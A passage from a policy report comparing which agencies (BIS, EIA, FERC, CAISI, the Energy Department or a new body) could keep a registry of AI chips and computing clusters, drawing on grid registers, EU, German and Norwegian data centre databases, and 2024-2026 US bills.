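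PJM's filing quotes another part of FERC's July order, which told NERC to change its rules so that it could register "computational load entities". NERC already keeps a public list of the power companies that must follow its standards. If it adds computing companies to this list, outsiders may be able to learn which companies they are, but the list might say little about individual sites. Nothing in Walton's account of the thresholds suggests that NERC wants chip counts.

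NERC's list would improve on PJM's register by leaving out steelworks and other industrial users, and it could cover the whole country. Six regional grid operators have filed their own proposals for large users, but Holland & Knight finds that these share common tools and do not form a national set of rules. Large parts of the South and West have no such operator. Texas is mostly outside FERC's authority over electricity markets but must follow NERC's reliability standards. A government that wanted one national list of very large computing sites would get closer to it through NERC than by combining regional registers.

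The voltage threshold would leave gaps, though. A 60-megawatt data centre that connects at 69 kilovolts would be on PJM's register, which has no minimum voltage, but outside both NERC's standards and the definition that FERC (2026) suggested in June. FERC's definition covers only new commercial and industrial users connecting above 69 kilovolts, and it excludes sites that share a location with a power plant under certain arrangements. A registry holder that combined these lists without adjusting for their definitions could wrongly conclude that a cluster was missing when its connection voltage had only excluded it from one of them.

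### Data centres with their own generators

Grid records are much less useful when a data centre makes its own power. Some sites use the grid but also have generators "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the connection, while others have no grid connection.

A data centre that generates its own power can look much smaller than it is if officials rely on its grid meter. If a site uses 400 megawatts and its own turbines supply 380, the meter shows only 20. In December 2025 FERC found that PJM's rules did not fully account for users with this kind of generation, according to Day Pitney's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Orders Major PJM Tariff Reforms for Co-Located Load* (2025). PJM's new register should help because it covers sites with their own generators and considers how much electricity they use. However, a site with no grid connection has no electricity supplier to report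 it.

Developers are planning a lot of behind-the-meter capacity. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* (spring 2026) cites a count by the research company Cleanview of at least 46 such data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. They average about 1.2 gigawatts each, the same as the planned demand of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Very few data centres have reached this size, so most of the 56 gigawatts must be unbuilt. For comparison, PJM expects all the data centres in its region to need about 29 gigawatts by 2030.

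Texas may have the largest gap in grid records of data centres' electricity use. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favours fossil fuels, cites estimates that nearly half of the gas power plants under construction in the state will supply data centres without connecting to a regional grid. Meta plans to run its El Paso data centre on 813 small generators. In southern New Mexico, a developer plans 2,880 megawatts of gas generation for a single project, more than the main electricity company in central New Mexico has in total.

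Rules that make connecting to the grid slower or more expensive may push more developers to generate their own power. In 2026 Texas paused data centre connections but exempted sites that powered themselves, which gave developers in a hurry another reason to choose the kind of site that grid operators know least about. The same could happen if a government used connection agreements to enforce a compute registry, since a company that wanted to hide chips could buy its own turbines.

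Sites that generate their own power still appear in other records. Gas generators usually need an air pollution permit, and a large site needs a pipeline. But permit records can also be incomplete. In 2025 an environmental group in Memphis used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Local officials later approved the 15. A registry holder would benefit from having both permit records and aerial photographs.

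### The EU's data centre database

The EU collects data from much smaller sites than the American grid registers do. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres to report every year if their IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for a few hundred H100s. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024.

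A European Commission regulation requires data centre operators to report each site's name, owner, operator and location, the installed power of its IT equipment, and its electricity and water use. Operators must also report how much heat they reuse, how much renewable energy they buy and how much data passes through the site. The separate figure for IT equipment is clearly more useful to an agency keeping a registry than a grid meter reading, which combines the electricity used by servers and cooling pumps.

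The regulation comes closer than any of the American grid registers to measuring computing power, because it requires an estimate of the servers' total capacity. But the estimate follows the EU's efficiency rules for ordinary servers, which were not designed to measure AI chips. The operator of a site with 10,000 H100s might report a capacity that mostly reflected the processors next to them. The database does not record the number or model of accelerators, so the Commission could not work out a site's TPP from it.

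In the first round, the Commission received data from only about a third of the sites it thought were covered. Timing may partly explain this, because member states had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, and penalties depend on those laws. Reporting should improve in later rounds. Even so, the result suggests that a low threshold makes full reporting harder to achieve. The Commission had to reach thousands of owners, many of whom had probably never dealt with it, whereas BIS's 2024 proposal would have involved very few companies.

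The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the data on individual sites confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish information about their data centres but lets them withhold trade secrets, so a cautious company can withhold a lot.

The database could help the AI Office, which is also part of the Commission and has no list of clusters. But the Commission's energy officials could not simply hand the data over, because they collected it under a different law with its own confidentiality rule. If the EU changed that rule, the AI Office could at least ask why a developer with a very large data centre had reported no large model. The developer might answer that the site only runs finished models, or that the chips belong to tenants.

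### Germany's register and the export control office

Germany went further than the EU required. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set up a national register of data centres and lowered the reporting threshold to 300 kilowatts. Operators report details including their site's size, electricity use and waste heat, and the government passes the data the EU requires to the EU database. The act requires many new data centres to reuse some of their heat, so the register was designed to help city heating companies find suppliers. The register does not record accelerators. The maximum fine under the act is €100,000, roughly the price of four H100s.

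The Federal Energy Efficiency Centre, part of the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), appears to be responsible for the register. BAFA also licenses German exports of dual-use goods and collects the country's declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On paper, BAFA therefore combines two of the three candidates for a compute registry and also has experience with treaty declarations.

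In practice, BAFA's energy and export licensing staff seem to work separately. The Energy Efficiency Act gives the licensing staff no obvious right to use the register, and BAFA has not announced any arrangement for comparing the two sets of records. BAFA's position is useful for a future registry mainly because one head could organise the exchange if parliament allowed it. Until then, an operator's energy report is no more likely to reach an export investigator than if another ministry held the register.

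Even if combined, BAFA's licence files and the energy register would not make a compute registry. The licence files cover chips that leave Germany for places outside the EU, and goods generally move within the EU without a licence. A data centre in Frankfurt can receive 10,000 chips from Taiwan without applying to BAFA. Like Malaysia's trade ministry, BAFA would know about chips leaving the country and about data centre sites, but not about chips arriving. To learn about those, it would have to add an import declaration or require data centres to report their chips in the energy register.

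Such a requirement could damage the register it was added to. German operators now report their waste heat to an office that wants them to sell it. If answers on the same form could lead to an export control investigation, some operators would probably answer more cautiously. EIA would run the same risk with an enforceable form.

### Norway's communications regulator

Norway gave the job of registering data centre operators to its telecoms regulator, the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), rather than to its energy regulator or export control authority. The Electronic Communications Act has required operators to register since January 2025. They have to say who owns and runs the business and what services they provide. The register does not appear to include accelerators.

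Ministers had two motives. Data centres had become important to the country's communications, so the act also requires operators to have adequate security and prepare for emergencies. The second motive was to find out who was using Norway's cheap hydroelectric power. In 2024 ministers made it clear that they did not welcome cryptocurrency miners, and they needed to know which companies were in the industry to steer it towards some uses and away from others.

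A communications regulator such as Norway's Nkom has some advantages over an energy agency. It already checks the security of technical sites, so its inspectors have a reason to go inside and ask who has access to the equipment. Its staff also understand networks, which helps in deciding whether machines in separate buildings form one cluster. Because Nkom regulates a site's services and not its electricity supply, it can treat a data centre with its own generators like any other.

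But Nkom's duty is to keep services running safely, and it has no particular knowledge of AI chips. Its register starts with operators, so like Malaysia's proposed law it could miss chips that belong to tenants. EU cybersecurity rules adopted in 2022 may help a little, because they require both cloud and data centre companies to register and list their internet addresses. A registry holder could use such a list to find companies that rent out computing power from someone else's building, and ask them for the chip records that the landlord cannot supply.

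## Proposals in the US Congress for another home

In April 2024 four US senators listed bodies that could handle federal oversight of AI models and the hardware behind them. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would give parts of this oversight to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or other bodies, but none has become law.

### The four options of 2024

Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to Senate colleagues setting out their framework for stopping advanced AI models from helping people develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). Developers would notify an "oversight entity" before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and would need a licence from it to release the model.

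The framework would also have required companies that sold or rented out large amounts of hardware for AI development to vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight entity. The senators suggested borrowing the threshold from Biden's executive order, so companies would probably have reported only the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s or more. The oversight entity could have compared what a cloud company bought with what it rented out, but the senators did not mention resale or ask where the chips were.

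They offered four possible homes for this work:

- An interagency body could draw on specialists from across the government and keep departments informed. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
- The Commerce Department could use BIS and NIST.
- The Energy Department knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long handled classified information.
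- A new agency would suit risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The senators did not choose among the four options or discuss their drawbacks. They were mainly looking for a body to license models, so some of their reasons don't apply to a registry. An interagency committee, for instance, may be good for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but one member agency would still have to keep the files, as the Treasury does for the foreign investment committee.

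### A Commerce bill and an Energy bill

The four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

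| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on clusters | Location and owner of each data centre above 10^20 operations per second | None |
| Reports on chips | How sellers and cloud companies vet foreign customers | None |
| Who receives reports | A new under secretary of commerce | The energy secretary, who receives information on models |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
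| Who appoints the head | The president, with the Senate's consent | No separate head; the energy secretary runs the programme |
| Limits on removing the head | None | None |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The Commerce office's cluster records would have contained very little detail, because the bill did not require owners to report a site's capacity, chips, operators or users. A site with 110,000 H100s would have had the same kind of entry as one with 500,000. The bill also left the timing of reports to later regulations and did not require updates, so an owner could have doubled the size of a registered site without telling the office.

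The senators' 2024 bill also required less reporting on chips than their framework had. The framework would have made sellers report large purchases by any buyer. Under the bill, sellers would collect the names and ultimate owners of foreign customers and find out where they would use the chips. Sellers would keep most of this information, and would tell the office only that they were following the rules and whether any customers or deals might threaten national security. If Nvidia sold 50,000 chips to an American cloud company, nobody would have to report the sale. The bill would therefore have left the same gap in information about domestic sales as BIS's licensing records do.

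The office combined several of the framework's options. It would have been a new body inside Commerce, with at least one employee on loan from each of eight agencies, including BIS, NIST and the Energy Department. The under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay, which would have helped recruit chip specialists. The bill authorised $50 million, about five times the Associated Press's figure for CAISI's yearly budget. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would have offered only advice and technical help. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

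The 2025 bill would require developers to give the energy secretary a model's code, training data and weights on request. The secretary could also ask for details of the training, which might include the cluster the developer used. A cloud company that owned chips but no large models would not have to comply with such requests.

The part of the bill most relevant to a registry would have the secretary send Congress a plan within 360 days. The plan would have to include proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. This would go further than a registry, because it would also track what the chips were doing. The secretary would also advise Congress on whether permanent oversight needed a new office, a new agency or more money, although the Energy Department might want that job itself.

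A company that withheld required information for 30 days would owe at most $30 million under the 2024 bill and at least $30 million under the 2025 bill. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so a $30 million fine would be about 1% of its value, but still far more than BIS can seek for an unanswered survey.

Neither bill would make the registry's totals more independent of the president. The 2024 bill would have given the under secretary no fixed term and let companies appeal to the commerce secretary if the office blocked a model. The other bill relies on the energy secretary, who is a member of the president's cabinet.

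### The Energy Department as a fourth candidate

EIA is part of the Energy Department, but if officials elsewhere in the department kept the registry, they could collect reports without promising statistical confidentiality. They could then use the reports against a company that lied.

The department's best qualification is its experience with hardware. Its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, which has more than 37,000 AMD accelerators. The staff who install these machines, replace failed chips and measure performance should be able to judge whether a cluster record is plausible. They could also help inspectors decide whether two halls full of chips form one cluster. The AI safety institutes appear to have little such experience.

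The department's experience with classified work also supports choosing it, because a full registry would be an obvious target for spies. Its management of the national database of nuclear material supports the choice less strongly, given the gaps that auditors found.

*Chemical Facility Security News*, a blog on security rules for the chemical industry, criticised Hawley's bill in a 2025 review for giving the department no new money. It also argued that compulsory reporting and fines would make the department a regulator in practice, and that active regulation would certainly follow. The second objection matters less for a registry, because any agency that keeps one must be able to compel reports. The lack of money is more serious. Laboratory staff could check a few sites, but regular inspections would take them away from their other work unless Congress paid for more people.

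The department would also have a conflict of interest, as it already does with nuclear material, because the registry would include its own machines. It buys accelerators from the companies whose sales it would be checking and has offered land at several of its sites for private AI data centres.

Finally, the department does not license chip exports and has no routine record of chip sales. It would need BIS's export files and new reports from sellers to check what data centres declared. Moving the registry from Commerce to Energy would therefore give the registry better hardware experts but leave much of the information they would need at BIS.

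### Which agencies the 2026 bills name

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed that data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more report to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes his bill, under which owners would disclose their electricity use, water use and backup power. New sites would have to report at least 180 days before opening. The two agencies would publish the reports, so BIS would not need special permission to use them.

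The bill would also override confidentiality clauses that prevent companies from making the required disclosures, which would remove one of the obstacles that Malaysian data centres raised. It sets fines of up to $100,000 a day for knowing violations but does not say which federal agency would collect them. The required data do not appear to include the number of chips, and a 25-megawatt site could hold any number up to about 36,000 H100s.

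Another of Warner's bills would have NIST keep a public registry of advanced AI models and would give the National Security Agency access to each model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding describes the bill without mentioning a register of the chips used to train the models.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) comes closer to naming an agency to keep cluster records. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on AI data centres. It would also ban new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. Whoever enforced the ban on upgrades would need to know what equipment each site already had.

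The *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026*, a House bill also from July, would have the assistant secretary of commerce for communications and information survey data centres' use of resources, according to the American Institute of Physics. Under the bills on chip location, reports would instead go to BIS. One amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would allow a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a chip's security check failed.

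Each of these bills covers only the part of the subject that worries its sponsor, whether that is electricity and water, dangerous models, or smuggling. None of them appears to give any agency a record of chips that Americans buy and use in the United States. Like the Chip Security Act, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 October the group adopted a charter that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. According to the White House, the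 group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The force appears to have no power of its own over chip or cluster records. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the force's charter asks it to recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing legal authorities. One of its leaders is building a system for AI companies to report hacks, breaches and similar problems. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton pointed to a recent incident to explain why the force was considering compulsory reports. But even a compulsory system would cover only incidents, so a company with 100,000 chips and no incidents would have nothing to report.

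The force could still affect a registry indirectly. It reports to the president, who could tell BIS to share its chip records with the force or to start surveying clusters again. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate task force that the Justice Department has set up to coordinate AI cases. That task force might help prosecute a company for lying to a registry, but it has no role in collecting the records.

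### A new agency

Congress could write a new agency's mandate for the registry and require reports from chip sellers, owners and landlords, instead of stretching a law on exports or defence production. The agency would also avoid the conflicts of interest that come from promoting exports or owning supercomputers that must be declared. Congress could give its leaders fixed terms, although Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 suggests that such terms might not protect them from removal.

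The law would be hard to pass. In June 2026 two House members published a 269-page draft on AI that would have gone to as many as eight committees. They split it into 11 bills to speed its passage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, one of the two members, called the process "frustratingly slow".

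Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and some want stronger AI laws. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto from Trump, who generally opposes strict regulation of AI. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take work from their committees. They might object to a new agency for the same reason.

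Companies would not start reporting as soon as Congress passed a law. The 2024 bill allowed 180 days to set up its office and a year to establish reporting procedures, and that office could have borrowed staff and buildings from Commerce. If Congress passed a law with the same timetable in mid-2027, the first reports might arrive in mid-2028. A completely new agency would probably take longer, and it would then have to use invoices to trace the chips sold in the meantime.

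Much of this delay would affect the other candidates too. BIS, CAISI and the Energy Department would each need a new law to run a permanent domestic registry, though BIS could survey large clusters under the Defense Production Act. Building a new agency might therefore take a year or two longer than giving the duty to an existing one.

A better argument against a new agency is that keeping the records may be too small a job to justify one. A registry of the largest clusters might need few more staff than a national nuclear account. The senators' framework avoided this problem by having the same body license models. But that body would then check companies' chips, penalise companies and decide whether they could release their products. Companies would have the same reason to be guarded with it as with a safety institute that could fine them.

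Congress could place the registry in an existing department and leave open the option of moving it later. Records can survive such a move, as the nuclear material database did when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A registry law could require the first department to store its records in a form that a later agency could take over, and require companies to keep reporting during the transfer.

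## The three candidates compared

Suppose an American company builds a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s in Ohio, on PJM's grid, with chips it bought in the United States. The cluster would cost about $512 million at 2025 prices and could train a large AI model. Comparing it with the reporting thresholds that governments and lawmakers have written shows how much each candidate for registry holder would know about it.

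### A cluster that falls between the thresholds

The thresholds use different units, so the cluster needs a figure in each. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for an H100, with an asterisk. According to a hardware guide from the University of Tübingen, the asterisk means "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the chip's speed by skipping some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the figure is half as high. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputers, gives it as 1,978.9 trillion. TPP uses this lower figure, so an H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A company that copied the datasheet figure would report twice its real capacity, and the registry holder would need staff who could spot the mistake.

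The cluster therefore has a capacity of about 260 million TPP and can perform up to 3.2 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second. Its power demand is less certain. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a reasonable allowance for the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards) brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 21 megawatts for the whole cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 16 megawatts. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the facility would draw about 26 megawatts at the meter, based on the 21-megawatt estimate.

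The table compares these figures with six thresholds. One comes from a House bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

| Threshold | The cluster's figure | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EIA's proposed survey: 1 MW of IT design capacity | 21 MW | Yes |
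| Senator Hawley's GRID Act: 20 MW | 21 MW, or 26 MW with cooling | Yes |
| Senator Warner's bill: 25 MW | 26 MW | Yes, narrowly |
| PJM's register: 50 MW | 26 MW | No |
| House bill on environmental reports: 50 MW | 26 MW | No |
| BIS's 2024 proposal: 10^20 operations per second | 3.2 × 10^19 | No |

Only EIA's survey covers the cluster comfortably, and statistical confidentiality would stop EIA from telling BIS about it. Coverage under the two Senate bills depends on details that have little to do with AI. With slightly better cooling, at a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, the site would need 24.5 megawatts for the same chips and Warner's bill would no longer apply. If each chip and its share of the server really needed only 1 kilowatt, the site would need less than 20 megawatts and neither bill would apply. But if the company built an identical cluster next door, the two would need 51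 megawatts together and PJM would register them as one site.

The Ohio cluster reaches about a third of BIS's 2024 threshold. The threshold excluded gains from sparsity but did not specify a number format, so a company might have reached it with about 50,500 H100s, counting 8-bit operations, or about 101,000, counting 16-bit ones. The cluster has too few chips either way, but at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 89 days. The proposal also covered training runs above that size, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). BIS might therefore have learned of a training run without having a record of the cluster.

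Treaty proposals set much lower limits. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit any cluster above 10^19 operations per second. The Ohio cluster is three times that size. The United States could sign such a treaty and have no usable federal record of a cluster that exceeded its limit.

BIS could learn much more if the company built the cluster abroad. In Malaysia, the November 2026 rule would require a licence or, because the owner is American, a report to BIS. Either would give BIS a chip record for the batch. In Germany, the supplier would need a licence if it knew the data centre would rent more than about 760 of the chips (less than 5% of the cluster) to Chinese companies, but not if the customers were ordinary European ones. The German energy register would list the site whether or not the supplier needed a licence.

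### From the meter back to the chips

Energy agencies start from the other end, with a site's electricity use. Imagine an official who knows only that a data centre draws a steady 25 megawatts and wants to work out its computing capacity:

Number of chips = power at the meter ÷ power usage effectiveness ÷ power per chip

At a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the computing equipment uses 20.8 megawatts. If all of that power goes to H100 servers at 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the site holds about 16,000 H100s, with a capacity of 254 million TPP.

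The answer is different for the B200, a later Nvidia chip. Tom's Hardware puts its rated power at 1,000 watts. If each chip needs 1.8 kilowatts with its share of the server and performs 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 36,000. The site would then hold only about 11,600 chips, but their total capacity would be 417 million TPP. The correct registry entry would be zero if the building contained bitcoin miners or a bank's ordinary servers.

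So the same meter reading could mean no AI computing power at all, 254 million TPP or 417 million TPP. Knowing the chip model would help but would not be enough to determine the computing power. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kilowatt a chip, 25 megawatts would power about 20,800 H100s, nearly 5,000 more than at 1.3 kilowatts. Chips also do not always draw their rated power, as Tom's Hardware points out, and operators may not switch them on until long after they arrive.

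A steady load also does not show that a site does AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and that EIA has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Working out what a site's chips are doing from its electricity use is even harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites estimates of the electricity a language model needs to answer one question, which range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours depending on the method.

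Load data are much better for checking an existing declaration. A company that declares 5,000 H100s at this site has accounted for about 8 megawatts, including cooling, and has to explain the other 17. A company that declares 50,000 has the opposite problem, because 25 megawatts can run at most about 36,000 H100s at full power, even if nothing else on the site uses electricity. It might be claiming chips it has already sold abroad. In both cases the meter reading gives an official a reason to ask questions, but the official still needs the chip records to compare it with.

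Small thefts would probably go unnoticed. If someone removed 1,000 chips from the Ohio cluster, its power demand would fall by about 1.6 megawatts, or 6%. A slow week or cold weather could reduce demand by a similar amount, and the operator could fill the empty racks with other machines. A thousand H100s are worth about $31 million, so missing such a theft would be a serious failure for a registry meant to catch smugglers. To detect it, an inspector would have to check the chips against a list of serial numbers.

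### Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones

*How to Catch a GPU* offers a way to sort out which of these methods does what. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and grouped their measures by the problem each one solves:

- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means following every new chip from the factory to a known site. They put chip location registries here.
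- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody has declared, for instance through power monitoring, satellite images or whistleblowers.
- **Preventing escape** means making sure that declared chips do not do forbidden work. Inspectors might watch the chips or rerun part of a training run to check what the developer said about it.

The paper does not discuss who should do the work in each category, but the candidates fit the categories fairly well. BIS's work is closest to tracking new chips, energy agencies could help find hidden ones, and an AI safety institute has the most relevant skills for checking how developers use them. A compute registry mainly involves tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It needs the institute's skills chiefly when a cluster's record includes its purpose.

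Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures that help compare BIS's approach with an energy agency's. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, traced 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Epoch looked only for large facilities. Still, researchers with no legal powers found owners for most of the chips, so an agency that could compel sellers to report should do considerably better. It would then have to ask the owners where the chips were.

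Data centres also get much harder to find as they get smaller. In one test that the paper cites, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, in satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a cluster's electricity use resembles that of a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse. At 100 kilowatts, a cluster fits inside a shipping container. An energy agency would probably notice the Ohio cluster because of its size, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, since its owner could, for example, generate power off the grid. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

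Energy records are a weaker basis for a registry because they are most reliable for very large sites, which are difficult to hide anyway, and least reliable for small ones, where the registry holder most needs help. Chip tracking does not have this problem, because a factory can record a chip's serial number whether the chip is going into a cluster of 100 or 100,000. If officials tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the registry began.

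### Scores on the four tests

The table applies the four tests to American agencies, with the British institute alongside CAISI. It lists the two kinds of energy agency separately because they have very different powers.

| Candidate | Access to data | Technical expertise | Enforcement reach | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control agency (BIS) | Good on exports, poor on chips bought and used at home | Classifies chips, but knows less about clusters | Strong over exporters, weak over domestic owners | Low: the president directs it, and its department promotes exports |
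| AI safety institute (CAISI, UK AISI) | Poor: what developers volunteer about their models | Strong on models and training, little on auditing hardware | None | Low: relies on ministers and on developers' goodwill |
| Energy statistics agency (EIA) | Fair on sites and power if its survey goes ahead, nothing yet on AI chips | Strong on surveys, weak on chips | Cannot use confidential answers against a company | High by law, though the president appoints its head |
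| Energy regulator (FERC) | Fair on large sites that use the grid | Strong on power supply, weak on chips | Strong in electricity markets, untested on chips | Moderate: a commission whose members serve fixed terms |

No candidate passes all four tests, but access to data is probably the easiest gap to fill. Congress could order chip sellers to send their records to any agency, so BIS's existing files mostly give it a head start. EIA's head start is smaller. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, said the agency did not have "a lot of visibility into" data centres, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

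Expertise is harder to move, but an agency can borrow it. The Energy Department's laboratories could lend hardware specialists to any of the candidates, and an institute could check developers' claims by reading another agency's records. The institutes' expertise is therefore a better reason to give them access to the registry than to have one of them keep it.

Congress could give another agency only some of BIS's enforcement powers without also moving export licensing. It could set new fines for false domestic reports and let any agency collect them, but only BIS could refuse an export licence or put a foreign data centre on its Entity List. Energy regulators have weaker enforcement powers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found in May that no binding energy standards applied explicitly to the operation of private data centres, so an energy official who discovered undeclared chips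 would have no obvious rule to enforce.

BIS can currently penalize illegal exports far more heavily than a failure to answer its surveys. If the Ohio company ignored a BIS survey, it could be fined at most $10,000, or 0.002% of what the cluster cost. If it illegally exported all the chips, it could owe more than $1 billion. The House bill on environmental reports has a better approach to domestic fines. It would base them on the facility's size and how long the operator failed to comply, though it sets no amounts.

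### Enforcement reach or independence

The hardest trade-off is between enforcement reach and independence, and part of it is unavoidable. If Congress let EIA fine companies over their survey answers, companies would stop giving the candid answers that confidentiality is meant to encourage.

BIS's lack of independence is different, because an agency does not need to take orders from the president to punish false chip records. The members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms and can still penalise licensees. BIS is under close political control because export policy is part of foreign policy. Congress could create an independent body to count chips and punish owners who lied, but that body would be separated from the licensing decisions that give BIS much of its power.

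BIS may also be too close to industry. In the Federal Register (2024), it justified its proposed reports partly by saying they would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful AI models. That aim is legitimate, but an agency that collects records to help an industry grow may be slow to accuse the industry's largest companies of falsifying them.

How much independence matters depends on what the government wants the registry for. If the aim is to catch smugglers, enforcement reach matters more, because investigators need to trace and seize particular chips, and an error in the national total does little harm. Political direction may even help if the president cares about smuggling. Independence matters more when a decision depends on the total, such as how many H200s Nvidia may sell to China or whether the country has kept within a treaty limit. In those cases,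 officials who want a particular answer should not be the only people who can see the records.

The main audience for an independent count is Congress and domestic companies that suspect their rivals of under-reporting. Independence would do less to convince other governments. China would have little reason to believe an American total just because it came from EIA rather than BIS, and would want inspectors or some other way to check for itself.

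A government may also find it easier to get agreement on records than on penalties. PJM's board proposed its register and its plan for cutting power together, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), but FERC rejected most of the plan for cutting power. A bill that combined a chip registry with severe new penalties might meet the same resistance, and disagreement over the penalties could keep the registry from passing. But a registry without penalties would mainly record companies with nothing to hide.

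### BIS holds everything

The simplest design gives BIS the whole job. Congress would require Nvidia and other sellers to report their sales, owners to confirm their stock once a year, and operators to file cluster records every quarter. For the Ohio cluster, BIS would have Nvidia's report of 16,384 chips sold and the operator's report of chips installed. If the operator declared only 15,000, BIS could send an inspector and then bring a case without another agency's help.

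BIS could also trace chips that a smuggler bought in the United States and shipped abroad, because it would keep the records of the domestic sale and the export together. Any design that splits these records needs another way to trace such chips.

The strongest objection is that nobody outside the Commerce Department could tell whether BIS's totals were right. The need to protect companies' secrets would justify keeping the records closed, but the secrecy would also protect BIS from embarrassment.

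The cap on chip sales to China shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Nvidia reports shipping 500,000 H200s to American customers, but BIS's staff find that American owners have confirmed only 400,000. Correcting the figure would lower the cap by 50,000 chips. A trade summit is two weeks away, and a political appointee asks the staff to keep checking until the summit ends. Nobody has falsified a record, but Nvidia goes on shipping chips under a cap that is too high.

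Congress could make this less likely by giving an outside auditor, such as GAO, the right to read the records and report on them. The auditor would need the sellers' and owners' original reports, since a BIS summary would contain the same wrong figure. It would also need to check the records regularly without waiting for a complaint, because few people outside BIS would know there was anything to complain about.

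### An institute holds the registry and BIS enforces

Congress could instead have CAISI keep the registry and leave penalties to BIS. Companies would send their chip and cluster records to CAISI, whose staff would compare them with what developers said about their models. BIS would see a company's file only when CAISI referred a case. An honest cloud company could then declare its clusters without handing its customer list to export investigators.

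Companies might not be very reassured by this. An institute that sends their files to an agency that can fine them is not so different from one that fines them itself, so CAISI could still lose some of the voluntary cooperation it needs for testing models. This is the most serious objection to the design. The separation would be especially weak in the United States, where CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could block a referral or tell CAISI to hand over a file it had not planned to refer.

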